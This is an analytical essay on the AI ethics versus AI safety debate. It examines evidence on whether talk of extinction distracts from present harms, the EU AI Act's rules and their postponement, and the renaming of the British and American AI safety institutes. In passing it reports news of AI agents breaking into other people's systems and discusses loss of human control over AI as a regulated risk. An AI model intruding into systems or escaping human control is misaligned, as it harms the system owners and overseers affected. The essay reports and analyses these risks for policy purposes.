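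The arguments about distraction, hype and capture hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but the reply to the hype argument grew stronger. The company heads who signed the one-sentence warning in 2023 gave up nothing by doing so, whereas in 2026 a researcher gave up shares, and OpenAI stopped training its best models and held back a finished product. These actions are consistent with Serazio's claim that a sincere warning can also sell, but they do not fit well with the simpler claim that the warnings are only a sales technique.

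The critics have also had to argue with new people, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) then devoted a May 2026 episode of their podcast to him, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, and Marx criticized an AI bill from Sanders that October. Sanders has spent decades attacking large corporations and has no AI product to sell, so the hype argument does not explain his position. His critics would have to show that he is mistaken about the risk, or that his concern about extinction detracts from the other causes he supports.

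## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

The distraction argument assumes that people who hear that AI could wipe out humanity come to care less about the harm it already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on about 10,800 people and found no consistent sign of it. But their experiments measured only individuals' opinions. Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts legislators, funders and journalists, and there is much less evidence about that.

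### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

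Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They later thought this wording mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in June they used all three questions.

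| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of reading about extinction | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
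| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effects are measured in points on the scale. A P-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance.

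Only one of the effects on present harms is negative, the direction expected if talk of extinction distracted people. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a very small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's. Half of the May participants were British, so a difference between the two countries is still possible. The paper's title is a little too confident. The narrower statement in its results section, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, fits the numbers better.

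Participants in June also thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described them as "much more worried" about present risks. His description needs some qualification, because participants clearly thought present harms more probable but rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The equal ratings are odd if participants took extinction literally, and may only mean that a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference.

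Because the groups differed only in what they read, the experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines change opinions immediately, but weaker evidence of what years of coverage do. Even the control group had lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more talk of extinction on people already exposed to it. Longer exposure can change opinions more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent at a public event at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who attend such an event are not typical, but those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

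Using ratings is also a problem because the distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, yet participants can give every harm a nine. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked outcomes, which forced them to choose, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings.

The participants in the Zurich study were also not deciding how to spend a research budget or a committee's time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, makes this point. It accepts that the Zurich result weighs against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It contrasts the result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented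 harms less visible.

### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear about extinction, so evidence about institutions has to come from what they did. Such evidence leaves cause and effect uncertain, a problem that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises about the link between extinction talk and investment. The two may have risen together because ChatGPT's success attracted investment and the faster development that followed caused fear, rather than because talk of extinction attracted investment.

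In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety camp, made an early attempt to check the claim against such evidence. Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter (now X) followers, grants and the history of environmentalism.

The policies were mostly evidence that talk of extinction had not drawn attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month that hypothetical harms divert resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference between June and November, though these are weaker evidence because introducing a bill takes little effort.

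Grunewald counted Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as some evidence that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, while accepting that an international meeting might reasonably concentrate on global dangers. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers had explained that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation.

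Grunewald also analyzed search data from January 2022 onward, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald conceded that the model probably left out other causes, and people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI.

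Well-known figures in AI ethics gained Twitter followers faster after the spring of 2023 than before. This is limited evidence that interest in present harms held up, because Emily Bender and others were prominent that year partly for disputing the extinction warnings, and new followers may have followed them because of that dispute instead.

Grants provide more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute also received a larger annual sum from Ford than before, and in November ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Warnings of extinction had evidently not stopped foundations from funding this work. But foundations can take months to decide on grants, so they may have made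 some of these decisions before the warnings. The amounts also don't show whether funding for safety grew faster, in which case the ethics side could have received more money but a smaller share of the total.

People sometimes compare the AI debate to environmentalism, where campaigners against habitat loss do not call climate change a distraction. Grunewald replied that the parallel is poor because few environmentalists care only about immediate damage, whereas many people in AI ethics reject the speculative risks altogether.

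Grunewald concluded that the evidence gave some reason to think present harms had not lost attention or resources so far, though no single indicator was conclusive. Eight months of data could not support a much stronger conclusion. Grunewald also came to think that the dispute mattered little, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would no longer disagree about whether talk of extinction was a distraction. This goes too far, since legislators who take both kinds of risk seriously still have to choose which bill to bring to a vote.

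### Which warnings move people to act

A longer record of searches suggests that extinction never held much public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the one-sentence Statement in May 2023, but at a very low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked a 16-year-old's suicide to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, but a subject that so few people looked up is unlikely to have drawn much attention away from other subjects.

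Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, but they concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilization. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

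Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

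The test measured what people found persuasive, not what they went on to do, and it covered only three of the many possible messages about extinction. The winning theme also had a weakness, because people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The results do not simply favor the ethics side either, since inequality, the theme closest to its concern with discrimination, also did poorly. The strongest themes, livelihoods and children, belong to neither camp in particular.

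Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with public concern about present harms and using that pressure to win audits, testing before release and liability rules that would also help against catastrophe. They concede that a campaign could stall after winning only shallow measures, such as age restrictions on chatbots. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to talk more about present harms, but doing so could also distract from the largest dangers if the resulting measures calm the public without addressing them.

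### Public priorities in 2026

These tests came before the warnings of September 2026, but polls taken before and after those warnings offer a rough national check. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put that figure at 53 percent at the end of September, after weeks of news about extinction and AI agents breaking into other people's systems. It also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A strong distraction effect should have lowered the share expecting harm in their daily lives by more than two points. However, other events in those six months could also have affected the result,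 and the question did not measure whether people wanted the government to deal with those harms first.

In late September, pollsters for the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults more directly about government priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

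When asked to choose, the public leans toward more familiar dangers. Quinnipiac University found that 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent more about autonomous agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned toward economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry. Neither choice exactly matches the split between ethics and safety, because using AI to build a weapon is also a safety concern, and much of the expected economic disruption has yet to happen.

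Worry about jobs grew in the same years that extinction became a familiar topic. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in June 2026. Measures that the ethics side has long wanted are popular. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76 percent of respondents wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

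Concern about extinction has grown mainly on the political left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. If concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms, the effect should appear among liberals. Yet Labow found Democrats about as likely as Republicans to want the government to protect workers.

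Experts do not fall neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 specialists chose the three of 24 risk areas that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, selected by 27 percent of the specialists, while 24 percent chose the centralization of power and 22 percent chose disinformation.

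### Where attention is scarce

The claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms now has little support. When the Zurich paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, publicly admitted having been wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan also rejected a version of the argument about advocacy groups and policy, saying that since Biden's executive order the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

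The evidence on policy is too weak to settle that second point. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, as it did with AI in their five-country survey of June 2025, institutions and elites have more influence over policy than popular demand does. A few officials could therefore change the agenda while opinion polls stayed the same. Officials also face limits that survey participants do not, such as how many sessions a summit can fit, how many hearings a committee can hold, and how many specialists a new agency can hire.

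The defensible version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction can push present harms off a particular agenda when the people who control it do not make room for both. Britain's 2023 summit is a plausible but modest example. To show that talk of extinction also displaced legislation, a critic would have to identify a specific bill and give reasons to think it would otherwise have passed despite industry lobbying and party conflict.

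## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the concerns of both sides. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others, such as hiring, credit and policing, to protect fundamental rights, the ethics side's main concern. It also regulates general-purpose models, and the strictest of those rules address dangers that worry the safety side, including loss of human control. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and was to take effect in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules on hiring, credit and policing but kept the dates for general-purpose models. This result is consistent with the distraction argument, but whether it supports the argument depends on why the EU postponed the rules.

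### Banned and high-risk uses

The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction covers only systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public has a few exceptions, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

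High-risk uses remain legal but carry duties. For example, under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the developer of a program that ranks job applications must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. The employer must assign competent staff to that oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the resulting decision significantly affects applicants, they can ask what part the system played in it.

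These duties are close to what the ethics side asks for, but they have gaps. Developers of hiring software check their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only uses listed as high-risk in the Act that may need an outside assessor. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities, and companies that evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Most private employers are exempt from this requirement.

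### The rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use for a regulator to classify. The Act therefore puts duties on the model's developer, who must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The published summary partly provides the disclosure that Gebru and colleagues demanded in 2023.

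The Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

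The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. Estimates put GPT-4 somewhat above the threshold, which therefore provides the definition that Margaret Mitchell found missing from the pause letter. However, the threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous it is. A new model can outperform an older one trained with more computing power, and small models can discriminate against people just as large ones can.

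### How the model rules entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with uses of AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes. Governments had begun drafting language on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made the issue central.

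People from both camps pushed for the chapter for different reasons, making it an incompletely theorized agreement. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for it because it was worried about what more capable models might do. In April 2023, two weeks after criticizing that institute's pause letter, Gebru joined the AI Now Institute and others in arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They argued that many present harms begin with the data and design choices behind a model, before any customer uses it.

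Resistance came mainly from companies and from governments that hoped to build up their own AI companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of the underlying models. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece by a self-described member of the safety community, contends that the French developer Mistral's close ties to President Macron "almost torpedoed the Act altogether". It adds that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for regulation. It also cites a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

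The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules. In December 2023, the two sides settled on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

Transformer reports that the AI safety and AI ethics communities both supported the Act. The article argues for cooperation, so it has a reason to stress agreement, and many rights groups were unhappy with the exceptions for police. Still, the threat in 2023 to the rules for general-purpose AI models came from national governments and developers, not from the ethics side. Both camps wanted those rules, even though they were arguing bitterly about extinction risk in the same months.

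### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify in detail which systemic risks a developer must look for. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still meet the law's requirements in some other way. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to July 10, 2025.

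In comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, objected that the list of systemic risks favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current risks to fundamental rights for which there was evidence. The drafts divided risks into two tiers, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes how the third draft changed the lower tier from "additional" to "optional." CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the optional tier included discrimination and privacy.

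Organizations and researchers protested to the Commission in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which answered three arguments for the change.

One argument was that the Code should build on safety frameworks many companies already used, so that it would be easy to comply with. The signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. This reply is strong because, if the Code took its list of risks from the companies' own documents, the companies would in effect have chosen what the law required of them.

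Another argument was that harm to rights arises in particular applications, so the companies that build the applications should assess it. The signatories answered that some of these risks come from how developers train and adjust the model itself. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that signed the letter, has compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard instead of certifying each vehicle separately. Both positions have some merit. A model that associates certain names with crime will bring that association into every product built on it, but whether a hiring program rejects more women also depends on how the employer sets it up.

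The last argument, a legal one, was that most discrimination does not qualify as a systemic risk, because such a risk has to result from unusually advanced capabilities and simpler models discriminate too. The signatories called this a misreading and cited a cross-party letter from the legislators who had negotiated the Act. The Act's wording gives each side some support. Its definition requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, but it also names fundamental rights, which would be pointless if no harm to rights could count.

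The dispute was not simply between ethics groups and safety groups. The signatories included children's rights and free expression organizations, but also The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work largely on the risks of advanced AI. Some criticism of the mandatory risks came from industry. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that better-evidenced risks were likely to get too few resources. CDT made a similar complaint but wanted more duties. Hugging Face's position pointed toward fewer, since it later objected that having to assess the selected risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

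The experts who chaired the drafting included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed both of the 2023 warnings. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, settled on four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
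- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Developers must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They then decide which of the risks they listed are systemic.

The developer of a model that gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names has to consider discrimination when compiling the list. But under the Code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could observe that older and smaller models have the same bias, conclude that the risk is not systemic, and stop there. It cannot dismiss loss of control in this way. For that risk, it has to work out scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it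 is acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well.

Discrimination therefore has more weight in the final Code than in the third draft, but less than the four specified risks. Developers must consider it but need not always test for it. Some harms to rights also fall under manipulation, which includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI evidently found the commitments on catastrophic risk easier to accept than the others.

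### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives July 27 as the date the amendments took effect, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

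| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None (added in 2026) | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
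| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The Act's duty to label synthetic media also applies, after a four-month extension for systems already on the market.

The delay will have effects long after 2027, because the high-risk rules exempt most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that selling or putting into service a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. General-purpose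 models have no lasting exemption, and developers must bring even those released before August 2025 into compliance by August 2027.

The Omnibus had mixed effects on the protection of rights. Besides the new ban, it allows more developers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it also softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and reduced the information that developers must register about systems they have judged not to be high-risk.

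The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. The European Parliament confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026. Without standards, a company has no agreed way to show that its hiring software meets the law. Yet the Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and the rules for those models took effect with the Code of Practice as a substitute. The EU could have prepared a substitute for high-risk systems too, though according to the Omnibus, the alternative guidance was also late.

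Businesses asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness was highly influential in Brussels, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay.

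Some critics of regulation wanted the Omnibus to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus had only postponed the problem, though its supporters presented it as a way to simplify the rules and improve competitiveness.

### Whether the split explains the difference

The rights-based rules have fared worse overall than the systemic-risk rules, although the bans took effect first and the EU has since added to them. The duties on hiring, credit and policing, which would affect far more organizations, are 16 months late, and the Code of Practice ranks discrimination below the dangers that most concern the safety side.

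Industry pressure explains the delay better than the split between safety and ethics does. The companies asked the EU to postpone both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models, so they were not favoring safety over ethics. The Commission had practical reasons to postpone only the high-risk rules. The rules on general-purpose models already applied when it made its proposal, and suspending a rule in force is harder than postponing one that has not begun. The high-risk rules also burden banks, manufacturers, employers and public bodies in every member state, all of which can complain to their own governments, while the systemic-risk rules affect a small number of developers, most of them outside Europe. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the agreement missed its expected date in April 2026 because of disagreements over AI in regulated products. Those disagreements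 were about the burden on manufacturers and had little to do with the risk of extinction.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics probably did shape the Code of Practice, though indirectly. The Code built on company frameworks that concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, largely because people worried about catastrophe had spent years persuading developers to prepare for these risks. Requiring developers to assess them therefore added little work, while an assessment of discrimination looked like an extra burden. Some safety-minded groups nevertheless opposed the outcome.

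A partly united front formed over the Code, and the final version restored some of what the third draft had removed. The signatories had asked for changes in this direction, though their protest may not have been the cause. A similar alliance might have persuaded legislators to narrow the Omnibus's exemption for systems already on the market. It probably would not have prevented the delay, because the standards were missing and governments wanted relief for their own companies.

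The EU's interest in frontier models has grown. In September 2026 it joined 20 governments in adopting *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). If the EU tightens the systemic-risk rules and postpones the high-risk rules again before December 2027, critics will have better evidence for the distraction argument than the Act has given them so far.

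## The government institutes for AI safety and their changes of name

In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. Companies cooperate with these institutes voluntarily, and neither institute can block a release. Both governments have since removed "safety" from the name, as has the international network that links such bodies. The renamed institutes still test models for weapons and cyberattack risks, but their stated mandates no longer include social concerns such as bias and privacy.

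| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science |

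### The Bletchley Park summit

Britain launched its institute at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The agenda focused on frontier models. Two days before the opening, more than 100 organizations called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) lists human rights groups, trade unions and academics among the signatories.

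The letter combined the distraction argument with the capture argument. In the passage UNI Global Union quotes, the signatories objected to speculation about "remote 'existential risks'" from systems built by the same corporations trying to shape the rules. They also objected to the guest list. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress complained that unions had no proper representation, even though AI was already affecting how employers hire and fire.

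The complaint about the guest list is independent of the one about the agenda. Workers had as much at stake as the executives who attended, even if governments were right to spend two days on frontier models.

According to the UK government's statement to Parliament, the countries at the summit committed to developing state-led testing, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The new institute's remit was broader than the summit's agenda suggested. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely.

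### Rights and safety under Biden

President Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the letter came out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), includes the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and it directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits.

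In March 2024 the White House budget office followed the order with guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. It defined two overlapping categories. A system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to government services. Software that screens job applicants is an example. A system was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, as software that controls a dam or a power grid could.

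Agencies had to assess the impact of either kind of system, test it under realistic conditions and keep people in charge of it. For rights-impacting systems they also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult the groups affected and give people a way to appeal.

These categories match the ethics and safety framings less closely than their names suggest. "Safety-impacting" used the older, broader sense of safety, which includes present dangers such as a faulty dam controller, whether or not advanced AI is involved. The order addressed the worry about frontier models in its reporting requirement instead. Still, the Biden administration had put the main concerns of both sides into one policy, and the two categories shared most of their requirements.

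This arrangement ended after the 2024 election. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, and that April the budget office merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The new guidance still required testing, human oversight and appeals but dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination. A closer alliance between safety and ethics advocates is unlikely to have saved the order, since the new president opposed it. A statute would have been harder to undo, but Congress had not passed one.

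### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

The British AI Safety Institute had a broad remit, and its early plans covered three risk areas taken from a government paper: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. In an early progress report, the institute said it had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It also announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts.

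On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

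Loss of human control, the safety side's most distinctive concern, remained in the institute's remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The institute also kept present harms from AI that are crimes, including fraud and abuse images, but gave up discrimination, which is harder to present as a threat to national security.

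Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the department was dealing with bias in other ways. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are trustworthy. Neither is an obvious substitute for a team that could look for bias in frontier models before release.

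Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little work on bias. If so, the renaming withdrew a promise to work on bias more than it ended existing research, but that promise was one of the few things the ethics side had gained from Bletchley.

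Critics of the change included people who work on present harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those alarmed. AI Now objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models' own weaknesses make them a national security risk when governments rely on them.

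The institute kept its funding after changing its name. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some of its work on society also survived. The AI Security Institute's website prominently features a study of how chatbots persuade people, published in Science, next to a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Work on persuasion may have survived because it matters both to people worried about misinformation and to those worried about manipulation by advanced AI.

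### The American institute becomes CAISI and then CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its original mandate included privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as SSTI reported, made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives the reaction of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

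CAISI kept making voluntary agreements with developers. NIST has announced an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, joint work with the British institute, and an agreement to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies buy.

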